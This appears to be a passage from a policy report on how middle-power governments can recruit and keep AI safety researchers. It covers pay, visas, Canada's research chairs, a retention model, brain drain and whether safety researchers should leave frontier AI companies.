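### Why AI safety may respond differently

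In these studies, a tax break could raise people's take-home pay by enough to matter, but it often can't for someone at a frontier company. At current British rates, a researcher on the UK AISI's top salary of £145,000 takes home roughly £89,000. Even if that researcher paid no income tax or national insurance, they would keep slightly less than someone on Anthropic's lowest London salary, who takes home about £150,000 after paying full tax. The Anthropic researcher would also have shares.

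When a country tries to recruit a particular alignment researcher, the current employer can respond by raising that person's pay. Employers could not easily do this for the thousands of people from many industries who moved to Denmark. There are also few alignment specialists, and an elasticity estimated from a large population is of little use in predicting whether any one of them will move.

But governments need not recruit only from that small group. In its agent safety advertisement, OpenAI tells applicants that they do not need prior experience in safety or alignment. If OpenAI can train good machine-learning researchers in safety, a government institute probably can too. The Danish and Italian results are a better guide to recruiting ordinary machine-learning researchers. Higher pay should also work well for recruiting academics. A Turing research associate who joined the UK AISI at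 Level 4, on £85,000 to £95,000, would earn at least 65% more.

Direct pay is a cheaper way to attract researchers than a tax break, because the government pays only the people it has chosen. Giving the largest technical allowance to all of the UK AISI's hundred or so technical staff would cost about £7m a year. Italy's tax break for researchers has recently cost €70m to €75m a year.

### Do fast visas help?

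A fast visa helps only researchers who already want to come. Britain's Global Talent visa, which opened in 2020, lets recognised researchers move without a job offer. Canada's Global Skills Strategy, launched in 2017, set a two-week processing standard for many skilled workers' permits. Singapore's Overseas Networks & Expertise Pass, available since 2023, lasts five years and does not tie its holder to one employer. There seem to be no published figures on how many AI safety researchers have used any of these routes.

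Visa rules can also work against public institutes. The Singaporean pass usually requires a salary of at least S$30,000 a month, far more than the UK AISI's best-paid staff earn. An institute in Singapore with a similar pay scale would have to rely on the pass's alternative route for people with outstanding achievements, and few junior researchers would meet that standard.

For government work, security clearance can take longer to arrange than a visa. In its call for agent specialists, the AI Security Institute strongly prefers people eligible for a counter-terrorist check, and a faster visa would not help them meet the check's usual residence requirement. Faster visas would also give the institute little advantage over companies, since Anthropic sponsors visas and retains an immigration lawyer, and OpenAI helps new employees relocate.

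### What Canada's money could buy instead

Canada's 2026 chairs cost C$504m for 64 established researchers. That is about C$7.9m each, or just under C$1m a year for eight years. The money pays for research teams as well as the chairholders, so these figures are not salaries.

The Government of Canada reports a larger total, over C$541m, because it includes about C$37m for 63 early-career researchers, or about C$590,000 each. Dividing the whole C$541m by the 64 chairs would therefore overstate the cost of a chair by around C$600,000.

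The C$1m for one chair is about £540,000, at roughly C$1.85 to the pound. That would pay three of the UK AISI's best-paid researchers, who each cost about £167,000 in salary and pension contributions. But an institute also needs managers, engineers and offices. The UK AISI's annual budget of £66m is more than £600,000 for each member of its technical staff, and by that measure one chair costs slightly less than one institute researcher. The second comparison is fairer because it includes those other costs, though the institute's budget also supports work by outsiders.

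The 64 chairs together cost C$63m a year, enough to run an institute about half the size of Britain's. Canada initially gave its own AI safety institute only C$50m for five years. The chairs cover many fields and will train students, so Canada has not wasted the money. But a government that specifically wanted AI safety research would get much more of it by hiring staff for an institute.

### Reasons other than money

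Nobody seems to have surveyed AI safety recruits about why they moved, so the evidence consists of individual cases and what employers advertise. The UK AISI promises access to unreleased models, opportunities to publish and freedom to pursue research "without product pressure". This is recruitment material, but the institute probably knows what attracts researchers, since it has persuaded more than a hundred technical people to work for government pay. Some of them could have earned several times as much at a company.

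Where people want to live strongly affects recruitment, and it can help or hurt a middle power. Anthropic's London advertisement says the alignment team's hub is in San Francisco and warns that London applicants may not hear back unless they are an unusually strong fit. Fewer high-paying company jobs are therefore open to someone who wants to stay in Britain for family reasons. Geoffrey Irving, by contrast, moved back to the Bay Area for family reasons. A country might do well to start by recruiting its own citizens at American companies, much as Italy started with its many graduates abroad.

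Politics is driving some academics out of the United States. According to BetaKit's *Canada poaches 64 global scholars in bid to bolster domestic talent pipeline* (2026), 48 of Canada's 64 recruits came from the United States, when the Trump administration had cut billions in research funding and restricted what scholars could study. Safety researchers at AI companies may have worried more about the June 2026 directive against foreign access to Anthropic's models, but there is no public sign that anyone left because of it.

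Very high pay does not always keep researchers either. Kabir mentions one who left Meta after a year despite a package reportedly worth more than $1bn, although that person may have had an even better offer. Wealth can also make it easier for researchers to accept government pay. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and OpenAI reportedly plans to, which could make thousands of employees multimillionaires. Once they can sell their shares, some safety researchers will no longer need a company salary, and a government that offers interesting work and hires quickly might recruit people it could not have afforded before.

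## Do recruited researchers stay?

Senior researchers who accept a large research chair usually stay while the funding lasts, and most say they would like to remain afterwards. The students and postdocs who come from abroad to work for them mostly leave. Evidence is much scarcer for the years after a chair's funding ends, which matter most to a country that wants lasting AI safety capacity.

An evaluator can easily ask recruits about their intentions before they go, but measuring a retention rate, the share of recruits still working in the host country after a stated time, requires finding them again years later. Researchers studying recruitment often skip this step. Shi and colleagues left out recruits who spent less than five years in China, and Bassetto and Ippedico had to assume how many returnees to Italy would stay once their tax break ended.

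### Canada's excellence chairs

Of the 29 researchers who won Canada's C$10m excellence chairs in the first two competitions, three left before their seven-year terms ended, according to the evaluation by SSHRC/NSERC. One of the three was from the first round of 19, a departure rate of less than 1% a year. Economics professors had a turnover rate of 4% to 10% in a study that the evaluators cite. But the award went to the university, so a chairholder who left early would presumably have given up the rest of the money. The low rate shows that researchers rarely leave while they have C$10m in funding, but it is weak evidence of whether they stay after the money runs out.

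At the time of the evaluation, the first-round terms had just ended or were about to end. Of the 18 remaining chairholders, 14 planned to stay at their university (78%, or 74% counting the one who had already left). The other four had not necessarily decided to leave. Those who were unsure mostly doubted that they could find similar funding or that the university would keep supporting their research.

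The evaluators also surveyed the members of the chairholders' teams, most of whom were students, postdocs and technical staff.

| Group | Measure | Stated or observed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round chairholders | Did not leave early | Observed | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| First-round chairholders | Planned to stay at their university | Stated | 14 of 18 (78%) |
| Current team members | Expected to work in Canada in five years | Stated | 217 of 330 (66%) |
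| Former team members with jobs | Worked in Canada | Observed | 71 of 129 (55%) |
| Former team members who had come from abroad | Remained in Canada | Observed | 11 of about 48 (23%) |

The 23% in the last row is the most worrying figure for a country that recruits internationally. The group has only about 48 people, so the true figure could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Only 37% of the team members the evaluators contacted completed the survey. Those who had left the country were probably harder to reach, in which case 23% is an overestimate.

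The gap between 78% and 23% is weak evidence that intentions are unreliable, because the two figures describe different people. Chairholders have a professorship and a laboratory, while postdocs have fixed-term contracts. It is fairer to compare the 66% of current team members who expected to work in Canada with the 55% of former members who did, which suggests that people were somewhat too optimistic about staying. However, both groups include Canadians, who had more reason to stay than someone who had moved from Germany or India for a three-year post.

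A country that wants expertise in a particular subject also needs people to stay in that subject. Only 52% of former team members with jobs still worked in the chair's field. If field and location were unrelated, fewer than three in ten would have been working both in Canada and in the field. The evaluators' case studies gave much more positive results, with former members in over 90% of cases saying they had found work in the field. But some chairholders had suggested whom to interview, and were more likely to think of people they still worked with. A government that asks its star recruits how their students are doing should expect the same bias.

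The results for junior staff probably overstate retention in AI safety. Most of the Canadian teams worked in subjects such as health and the environment, where a new PhD is unlikely to have an offer from San Francisco at several times the local salary. The results for chairholders are harder to apply to AI safety, because established AI professors have better outside offers but also more freedom to combine a university post with other work.

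The evaluators expected to learn more from their next study, when the first-round chairs would have been over for more than five years. The publications page of the Canada Excellence Research Chairs lists evaluations from 2014 and 2020, but none since. Entries in the program's *Laureates*, a list of people who have completed their terms, mostly describe their research, though a few mention commitments that would be hard to leave. Lara Mahal founded an institute at the University of Alberta in 2022 that now has 31 faculty members, and Sriram Subramaniam has directed a C$42m pandemic-preparedness project in British Columbia since 2024. Both won their chairs in the 2018 competition, so it is too early to say whether they will stay for long after the award.

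### What happened when the Canada 150 money ended

In 2017, Canada launched another set of chairs to mark its 150th anniversary. They paid C$350,000 or C$1m a year for seven years and brought in about 25 researchers. Funding ended in 2025, when 20 of the chairs were still active, according to University Affairs' *The C150 Research Chairs program is ending*. If all the others had left Canada, the departure rate would have been roughly 3% a year. The true rate may be lower, since some may have retired or taken other jobs in the country.

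Most of the remaining chairholders said they intended to stay. Donna Rose Addis, a neuroscientist from New Zealand, planned to apply for Canadian citizenship. Jennifer Welsh had become director of the McGill public policy school she had come to help build. But University Affairs was writing about scholars who were "staying rooted in Canada", so it was unlikely to feature anyone who planned to leave.

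The chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik was much more worried about money. He had left Harvard for the University of Toronto partly because of Donald Trump's first election, and had built a group of more than 40 people who use AI to discover materials. In 2025 he was about to lose the Canada 150 chair, a second chair from CIFAR and some American funding. He predicted that his group could shrink to 10 people by 2026.

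The laboratory does not seem to have shrunk to ten people. In August 2026 its website, Matter Lab's *People*, listed 34, including 13 postdocs and 14 graduate students. University web pages are often out of date, but this one would have to be badly wrong to hide such a fall. Aspuru-Guzik evidently found other money. He and 27 other scholars became eligible for a total of more than $18m in private fellowships, according to Acceleration Consortium's *Alán Aspuru-Guzik named AI2050 senior fellow by Schmidt Sciences* (2025). CIFAR still lists him as one of its AI chairs, which suggests that it renewed the award. He also directs a research consortium at the university. By March 2026 the consortium had completed only three years of a seven-year federal grant, according to Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report* (2026).

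Aspuru-Guzik, a well-known scientist, is a poor guide to the other 19 chairholders. He works in a field that companies want to fund, and he is a senior director at Nvidia as well as a professor. He made his prediction while urging the prime minister to triple research funding, which gave him a reason to describe the worst case. Even so, he stayed because he had several overlapping grants. Someone with a single source of money would have been in real trouble, and an alignment researcher who depends on one government programme is closer to that situation.

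### The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs

CIFAR's AI chairs are the closest case to AI safety. They support professors at Canada's three national AI institutes, Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute. Some holders came from abroad, and others were already in Canada, where the programme aims to keep them. Several now work on safety, including Yoshua Bengio, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis. Papernot and Régis direct CIFAR's research programme for the Canadian AISI.

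The number of chairs rose from 113 in 2021–22 to 121 a year later and 129 in 2023–24, according to the federal industry department's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (ISED, 2025). This growth shows only the difference between arrivals and departures, although it is sometimes treated as evidence of retention. A programme would grow by eight whether it appointed eight people and lost nobody or appointed 20 and lost 12.

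In the same evaluation's survey of chairholders, 61% said they had considered a research post abroad. About two-thirds of these had looked only at foreign institutions, and the rest had also considered others in Canada. Another 19% said they had considered only a position at CIFAR, an answer that makes sense only if the question was about when they were deciding whether to take the chair. The 61% therefore chose Canada after considering posts abroad, which is mildly encouraging, and the figure doesn't measure how many are now thinking of leaving. The survey left out researchers who considered the same options and went elsewhere.

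The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, ranked Canada second in the world in 2019 for its share of the top 0.5% of AI researchers, at 10%. By 2022 Canada had fallen to sixth, with 3%.

This fall could have happened without anyone leaving. Suppose a country has ten of the world's 100 elite researchers. If all ten stay but growth in other countries expands the elite to about 330, the country's share drops to 3%. If the elite stays at 100, seven of the ten must drop out of it, but they could do so without leaving the country if researchers elsewhere overtook them. ISED's explanation is that Canada's AI research capacity grew, but other countries' grew faster. That is plausible, though growth in overall capacity is weak evidence about the top 0.5%. To find out how many people emigrated, someone would have to check where the elite researchers of 2019 worked in 2022.

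Whether a researcher counts as having stayed can depend on the date of the check. The chemist Tomislav Friščić left McGill for the University of Birmingham, and McGill announced in August 2026 that he is returning with one of Canada's new research chairs. Anyone counting while he was in Birmingham would have recorded a loss. David Krueger left the UK AISI after six months and now holds a CIFAR chair at Mila, so he adds to Canada's capacity rather than Britain's.

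Some of the researchers Canada has kept also work for companies. At least 13 chairholders have a company among the affiliations that CIFAR lists. Roger Grosse's entry includes Anthropic, Jeff Clune's includes Google DeepMind and Joelle Pineau's includes Cohere. At least one entry is out of date, because it still lists Google Brain, which became part of Google DeepMind in 2023. The list also doesn't show how people divide their time. A professor who spends four days a week at a company counts as fully retained, although Canada has lost much of that person's research. But some of them might have left altogether if they had been forced to choose.

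The programme is growing quickly. In May 2026 CIFAR announced 42 chairs with C$24m in federal funding. BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid "global war" for talent* reports that 20 were new and the rest were renewals. A month later the government promised to raise the total from 143 to nearly 200, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. By autumn CIFAR had made six more appointments. McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* reports that one went to AJung Moon, who works on evaluating robot safety.

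The renewals could provide the best evidence on retention, since in each case a professor who could have left signed up again. But the announcements don't give the number of professors who were eligible to renew, so 22 renewals could be an excellent rate or a poor one. Rapid expansion will also make departures harder to notice, because with more than 50 posts to fill, CIFAR could lose a dozen people and still report record growth.

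### How departures limit the size of a team

A simple model shows how much retention matters. Suppose an institute starts with nobody and hires H people a year, while a fraction d of its current staff leaves each year. If it has N staff, it gains H a year and loses dN, so N changes at the rate H − dN. Starting from zero, the number of staff after t years is

N(t) = (H/d)(1 − e^(−dt))

At first there are few people who could leave, and the team grows by almost H a year. As it gets bigger, departures increase until they equal hiring, and the team stops growing at H/d people. The average recruit stays for 1/d years.

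With 20 hires a year, the model gives these results:

| Departure rate | Average stay | Staff after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 38 | 88 | 157 | 400 |
| 15% | 6.7 years | 35 | 70 | 104 | 133 |
| 30% | 3.3 years | 30 | 52 | 63 | 67 |

The lowest departure rate is roughly what one might expect of tenured professors. The highest is similar to that of the Canadian research teams, whose members had been on their teams about three years on average when they answered the survey. A government institute's rate is probably in between, although turnover was high among the UK AISI's best-known early recruits.

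Retention hardly affects the size of a team in the first two years. An institute that loses 30% of its staff a year has only about five fewer people after two years than one that loses 15%, but 40 fewer after ten. Governments that want quick results therefore have little immediate reason to spend money on keeping staff, and they may be out of office by the time the problem is obvious.

The institute can make up for departures by hiring more people. To reach 70 people in five years with a 30% departure rate, it would need 27 hires a year instead of 20. To maintain 133 people permanently, it would need 40 a year, twice as many as at 15%. But the team would be less experienced, with about a quarter of its staff always in their first year. Because the field is short of supervisors, this inexperience could do more harm than one would expect from these figures.

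Departure rates also differ within a team. Suppose the 20 annual hires consist of two senior researchers, who leave at 5% a year, and 18 junior ones, who leave at 30%. After five years the institute has nine seniors and 47 juniors. After 20 years it has 25 seniors but only 60 juniors. By then seniors make up nearly a third of the staff, though they are only a tenth of the hires. The institute can therefore tolerate high junior turnover if its seniors stay, as universities have long done.

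The model assumes that people leave independently and at a steady rate, but departures can come in clusters. In the Canadian survey, five former team members said they had left because the chairholder did. Funding that ends on a fixed date may have a bigger effect, because a whole team can lose its contracts in the same year. If an institute lost 1% of its researchers a year for seven years and 50% in the eighth, its retention record would look excellent until it was too late to prevent the departures.

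### What predicts staying

Job security seems to matter most. On Canada's excellence teams, 79% of faculty members expected to be at the same university in five years, compared with 40% of students, postdocs and other staff. Former members most often said they left because they found another job, their contract ended or they finished their studies. Fewer than 10% gave a negative reason, such as dissatisfaction with the leadership, so a permanent job might have kept some of those who left.

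The main question for chairholders was what would replace the original grant. Those who planned to stay told SSHRC/NSERC that they had built too much to leave behind, including laboratories, research programmes and partnerships. Around three-quarters of the chairholders from the first two rounds had also joined projects under another large federal fund, and four were leading one. Some may have joined because they already wanted to stay, since someone planning to leave would have less reason to take on a seven-year project. Still, Aspuru-Guzik also had new funding, and it is hard to see how he could have kept his group together without it.

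Universities' promises were less reliable. The evaluation found that some host universities had been vague about what they would provide after the award, and one chairholder had much less autonomy than expected. The evaluators recommended that universities make concrete commitments when they apply and that someone check whether they keep them. Many chairholders and university officials also disliked how abruptly the funding ended. Reducing it gradually would give teams time to find other grants. These changes would cost little compared with recruiting a replacement.

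Family ties are harder for a government to influence. Among the 30 team members who expected to be working or studying abroad in five years, 37% said their family or friends were mostly elsewhere, and 23% preferred the research opportunities in another country. The sample is small, but the responses match Geoffrey Irving's reason for leaving the UK AISI. Citizens returning from abroad may therefore stay longer than other recruits with the same job.

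AI researchers also need a great deal of computing power, which most of the Canadian chairholders did not need. ISED's interviewees said that having it at the AI institutes helped attract talent, and a lack of it presumably makes people more likely to leave. Canada's project to provide more ran one to two years late, mainly because procurement was slow and equipment was scarce. But interviewees said that the chairs' five years of stable funding lets holders move quickly into new topics, including AI safety.

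None of this evidence is experimental. No one has randomly assigned recruits to permanent or fixed-term posts, and universities offer the best terms to the people they most want to keep, so differences in retention may not be due to the terms themselves. Researchers' own explanations are also incomplete, because few admit to government evaluators that they are waiting for a better offer.

Canada's newest chairs have eight-year terms that begin in July 2027, so the first full test of whether their holders stay without the money will come after mid-2035. Before then, the government could learn much of what it needs by publishing each year where the people it has already recruited are working.

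## Who loses researchers when a country recruits?

A country that hires an AI safety researcher usually takes them from another country, a university or a company. The loss does not always leave that place worse off. Economists have found that the chance to emigrate may lead so many people to train that their country ends up with more skilled workers than before. This probably won't happen soon in AI safety, because too few people can teach it, so poorer countries have the most to lose. But most of the recruits whose careers are easy to trace came from universities and companies in rich countries. For them, the main question is whether recruitment creates new safety research or only moves it.

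Researchers move in three main directions. Students leave poorer countries for middle powers, often before they have done any research. Established researchers leave middle powers for the United States, where pay is higher. People also leave universities and governments for AI companies, sometimes without moving house, because the companies have offices in cities such as London. These moves are a brain drain only if the losses last and exceed the gains from people who return or who train because they hope to leave too.

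The idea of brain drain began as a complaint from a middle power, Britain. The Royal Society defined the term in 1963 as the migration of British scientists to the United States, according to *An analysis of national collaboration with Spanish researchers abroad*.

### What "30 to 1" means

In October 2026, newspapers reported a ratio for AI researchers moving between China and the United States. A summary of The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) put it at 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States for every one who "made the opposite journey". IANS, in *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), interpreted this as one researcher having moved from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers working in America.

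In Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang found 30 researchers working in the United States whose first degree was from China for each researcher working in China whose first degree was from the United States. The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022, so the imbalance has shrunk by about a third. These figures are based on where people work and don't count moves between countries.

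Defining a person's origin by their first degree produces odd results. A Chinese citizen who went to college in California and then took a job in Beijing counts as an American working in China. Someone who earned a first degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate at Stanford, then returned to Beijing, counts on neither side of the ratio. The ratio therefore leaves out most of the people China's return grants are meant to attract.

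Ma and Yang also give the United States a net gain of 2,145 researchers "in 2025" and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures reflect moves made over whole careers, not just in 2025. In Ma and Yang's sample of over 10,000 people, 34% worked in the United States and 13% had taken their first degree there. The difference is 21% of the sample, or about 2,150 people, which almost exactly matches the reported gain.

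| Top AI researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Took first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those with Chinese first degrees who work in China | 57% | 69% |

The sample consists of people with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the career histories come from OpenReview, the conference's submission platform, where researchers enter their own details. Researchers with complete entries may differ from the rest. The published results also don't separate safety researchers from everyone else, so they are a guide to the pool that safety programmes recruit from.

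### Middle powers lose people too

South Korea retains its researchers well, with 77% of those who took their first degree there still working in the country, compared with 89% for the United States and only 60% for Europe. The European figure seems to treat the continent as a single place. If so, a German graduate working in Zurich counts as retained, and the rate for Germany alone would be lower. Even so, the Carnegie Endowment found that Europe had become slightly more attractive to work in since 2022. A country can lose many of its own graduates and still do reasonably well by hiring graduates from elsewhere.

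Canada both recruits researchers and loses them. *Brain drain or brain gain?*, a review in *Science* by Batista, Han and colleagues (2025), cites an estimate that two-thirds of software engineering graduates from the country's top universities are abroad. By comparison, Canada's new research chairs bring in only 64 people across all subjects.

Few top researchers who have settled in the United States later move to a middle power. Using its own update of a Paulson Institute dataset, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) tracked 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten were at Chinese ones. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* reports that the remaining three had moved to other countries. Middle powers together therefore attracted at most three of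 the 100.

That might be changing. IANS points out that many of the people in the NeurIPS data decided to move to America years ago, before the recent visa restrictions and research cuts. The Trump administration has since proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. If this deters people, the effect will appear first among new graduates, who are also easier to recruit than researchers who already have a laboratory and a mortgage in California.

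### Does emigration harm the country people leave?

The direct loss can be very large. Batista and colleagues report that 91% of Ethiopian-born people with doctorates live abroad, as do a third of the doctors trained in Ghana. Their home governments often paid for much of that training. The loss can also affect people who stay. In Italy, an outflow of young skilled people one standard deviation above average after a recession reduced the creation of new firms by 4.8%. When eastern European countries joined the EU and their graduates could work in the west, productivity at home fell by 6%, though firms recovered over time.

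Emigrants don't always keep up their links with home. After the EU expanded, cross-border research collaborations in the new member states fell, because the researchers with the best foreign contacts were among those who left.

The opposing case is that more students will study for a qualification if it offers a chance of a much better-paid job abroad, and many of them will never leave. A 10% rise in the earnings of Indians in the United States, caused by migration opportunities, increased information technology employment in India by 5.8%. Emigrants also send back money and ideas, and some return with new skills. Batista and colleagues conclude that migration opportunities often increase the number of skilled people in the country of origin.

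The size of the gain varies a lot. In Fiji, discrimination led many ethnic Indians to seek qualifications that would help them emigrate. Yang, Batista and colleagues (2026), in *International Migration*, report 1.1 new skilled workers in Fiji for each one who left, so the country gained only slightly more than it lost.

### The Filipino nurses

The best-known example of a gain comes from nursing. In 2000 the United States made many more visas available to foreign nurses, and the number of Filipino nurses moving there rose from fewer than 2,000 a year to about 7,000 in 2006. A former Philippine health secretary warned that the country would be "bled dry of nurses". The extra visas ran out early in 2007, and migration fell back to roughly its old level.

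*Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital* (Abarcar and Theoharides, 2021) compares provinces that had traditionally sent many nurses to America with provinces that had sent few. Nursing enrolment rose faster in the first group when US visas for nurses became available, then fell when the visas ran out. The fall makes the result much more convincing, because a rival explanation would have to account for both changes.

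National enrolment in nursing degrees rose from 90,000 to over 400,000 in six years. Abarcar and Theoharides estimate that for each additional nurse who emigrated, about nine more qualified at home. Simple totals give a lower ratio of about four to one, since 113,775 nurses gained licences between 2000 and 2006 and 26,835 left for the United States. Part of the difference is probably because a nursing degree takes four years, so many students who enrolled during the boom graduated after 2006.

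That delay also helped the Philippines keep its nurses. A student who enrolled in 2005 would have graduated in 2009, when few American visas were left. The country gained a nurse, but the student might have preferred another career. Most of the extra students had switched from other subjects, so other professions may have lost recruits. Pass rates in the licensing exam fell, although the number passing still rose sharply.

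### Would the same thing happen in AI safety?

AI safety jobs pay very well by the standards of most countries, which gives people an incentive to train for them. But employers are so selective that many who train will not get a job abroad. Filipino nursing students are in a similar position.

Training replacements for researchers who leave requires teachers. In the Philippines, private colleges that had never taught nursing opened nursing programmes, and the country had plenty of nurses who could teach. Abarcar and Theoharides doubt that universities in sub-Saharan Africa could expand as readily, even in established subjects. Research training in AI safety is harder to expand because each student needs a supervisor, and supervisors are scarce everywhere.

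A country with four supervisors who can each take three new research students a year can train 12 a year. If a foreign institute hires one of the graduates, the country loses one person but can still train 12 more the next year. If the institute hires a supervisor, the country can train only nine a year, however many people apply. Recruiting a small country's senior researchers therefore does much more damage than recruiting its graduates. Introductory courses such as ARENA are less vulnerable, because one teacher can use existing materials to teach a large class.

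Graduates who stay also need jobs in their field. Many Filipino nurses who never emigrated found nursing jobs at home. But when Segun and colleagues wrote in 2025, Africa had no dedicated AI safety institute, so most graduates there would have had to take other jobs. Their training would still be useful to employers such as a bank in Lagos that needs to test a language model, but the country would gain good engineers rather than safety researchers.

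Returning researchers may help more. Batista and colleagues cite a study in which the return of one American-trained African scientist led colleagues who had never left to publish 12% more. Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* describes similar benefits in China, where almost 10,000 scientists returned between 2004 and 2022. After local researchers first wrote a paper with a returnee, a citation-based measure of their work's quality rose by about 8% in the same year and 15% within three years.

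Stanford SCCEI also reports that one more returnee at a typical institution was associated with a 17% improvement among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee or a foreign co-author. That figure is less certain, because returnees may choose institutions that are about to improve. The benefits were largest in chemistry and physics and weak or absent in the life sciences, and the study did not cover machine-learning conferences. More importantly, the returnees in both studies had colleagues they could help. Someone who returned to a city without a safety group would have to build one first.

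### From public research to companies

A university can lose researchers to companies without its country losing any. Of the 87 Chinese researchers who stayed in the United States, 41 worked for American companies by 2025 and 40 were professors. Many had moved from universities to companies in the previous six years. American universities probably lost more of these researchers to American companies than to China.

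The same thing can happen in a middle power when an American company opens an office there. A researcher who left the Alan Turing Institute for Anthropic's London office would still count as working in Europe, so Carnegie's retention rate would not change. Britain would still collect the researcher's taxes, and the researcher might later return to independent research, but until then the company would decide what that person studied and published. Higher pay at such companies makes these moves tempting.

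People also move from companies to government, as Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung did when they joined the UK AISI. Companies can afford to train people whom a government then hires, so a company's local office both competes with a national institute for researchers and supplies it with them. Which effect is larger probably depends on how easily the institute can hire people mid-career.

### Does recruitment add to the world's safety research?

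A new post adds one researcher to the field wherever the first recruit comes from, as long as each employer that loses someone fills the vacancy. Suppose Canada fills a new post with someone from the UK AISI, the institute hires a replacement from a university, and the university hires a machine-learning researcher who has never worked on safety. The field gains one researcher, as it would have if Canada had hired the newcomer directly.

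Senior researchers are so hard to find that some employers don't replace those who leave. If an institute loses one and takes a year to find another, its junior staff may get much less done in the meantime. New junior posts therefore probably add more to the world's safety research capacity than new senior ones, but a country that creates only junior posts will have nobody to supervise the people it hires.

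When a country hires from a frontier company, the company can usually afford a replacement, and the recruit brings knowledge that papers leave out. Lizzi Lee, a China specialist at the Asia Society, told Times Higher Education that researchers take "tacit knowledge" with them, such as the ability to spot the most useful research questions. A former company researcher will also know roughly how developers train and test their models, although confidentiality agreements will limit what the recruit can share. But the recruit loses access to the company's unreleased models and to the people who decide how to train them.

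Recruiting from another public institute adds the least to overall independent research capacity. If Canada and Britain bid for the same evaluator, they may only raise that person's pay. The move can still be worthwhile if it gives a junior researcher their own team for the first time, since most of the benefit of China's programme for young scientists came from giving them teams.

Hiring from outside the field is the surest way to add a safety researcher, and OpenAI already does this for some safety jobs. But newcomers need supervision and may publish less for some years, as did the recruits to China who changed research direction. Their previous field also loses a researcher, much as other professions in the Philippines lost students to nursing. Machine learning is large enough that losing a few hundred researchers would barely affect it.

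### Should safety researchers leave the frontier companies?

In September 2026, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic decided to leave the industry. AFP's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reported that the researcher accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to build AI that can improve itself. Staff also resigned from OpenAI, and in October Yoshua Bengio publicly urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies.

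People outside a company are freer to publish bad news about its models. Having respected safety researchers on staff can also reassure customers and politicians more than the company's conduct justifies. Because senior researchers are so scarce outside companies, each one who leaves for an institute or university could make several junior posts there useful. Bengio has an interest in such moves, since LawZero is recruiting.

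The case for staying at an AI company is that insiders can fix problems before release, while outsiders mostly report them. Staff who leave also can't choose their replacements, and a company that lost its most worried employees might become less careful. This would directly affect middle powers, because their institutes depend on people inside the companies who argue for giving outside testers access.

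This dispute depends on how much influence safety staff have over what their companies release, which outsiders can rarely check. A researcher should probably stay if their objections regularly change decisions, and has good reason to leave if those objections have no effect. What researchers do after leaving matters more to a middle power. They can continue safety work outside the industry, but those who give it up add nothing to independent research.

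There is little public sign that the 2026 resignations have brought senior people to middle-power institutes. The best-known moves from frontier companies to such an institute, Irving's and Leung's, happened years earlier. A government that wants to recruit people who have just resigned on principle would need to hire them within weeks, since they are unlikely to wait 19 months for a research chair to start.

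### What recruiting countries can do

Batista and colleagues advise governments to try to increase the benefits of emigration rather than restrict it. They admit that there is much less evidence on how to do this than on emigration itself.

Joint posts look most promising for AI safety because they let countries share supervisors' time. Argentina and Colombia set up networks that let their scientists abroad contribute to research at home without giving up their jobs. Argentina has also tried to link emigrants to its institutions and bring them back, with mixed success, according to *Integration between the knowledge diaspora and their country of origin*. A Kenyan researcher at an institute in London could supervise two students in Nairobi. The work would have to use open-weight models or published methods, since the institute could not share a developer's unreleased model. Joint posts can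 cause political trouble, as they did under China's Thousand Talents Plan.

A visiting term that requires researchers to return home, like a Fulbright fellowship, is easier to arrange. Fulbright fellows are cited 90% more in their home countries than a comparison group. But Kahn and MacGarvie found that researchers who had to leave America for a poor country published much less afterwards. A returning visitor would also need a grant and a computing budget.

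Foreign institutes can hire people to work remotely, since evaluating a model through its developer's public interface needs little equipment. Local universities can still lose staff this way, even if nobody emigrates. In *Challenges and strategies for the internationalization of higher education*, a participant from Dakar complained that outside funders set up research beyond the universities and target the universities' "pretty well-trained individuals". A supervisor who took such a job would stop teaching, even while living in the same city. The foreign institute could avoid this by hiring the supervisor part time and paying the university for the hours it loses.

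The recruiting country could also pay for trainees in the country of origin. Batista and colleagues describe proposals for "global skill partnerships", which share the cost of training between public and private funders, but nobody has yet rigorously tested them at scale. Adding the equivalent of one of CIFAR's C$100,000 safety grants to a research chair worth C$1m a year would raise the chair's cost by a tenth, and the money would buy more in Nairobi than in Toronto. If the chair had gone to one of the few supervisors in the country of origin, the trainees would still need someone to teach them, so the grant should come with a share of the recruited supervisor's time.

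## Can recruits do credible work without their own frontier models?

Recruits can do credible safety research without building a frontier model, and much of the work requires only a public interface or an open-weight model. But they need a developer's cooperation to find out what a new model can do before its wide release. In 2026 the US government interfered with that cooperation twice, even for close allies.

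### What researchers can learn at each level of access

A researcher using a public interface sends text to a model running on the developer's computers and reads the replies. The UK AISI needed only this access in 2024 to find that basic jailbreaks defeated the safeguards of public models. The developers' own safety reports could not have settled whether those safeguards held up against people the developers had not chosen.

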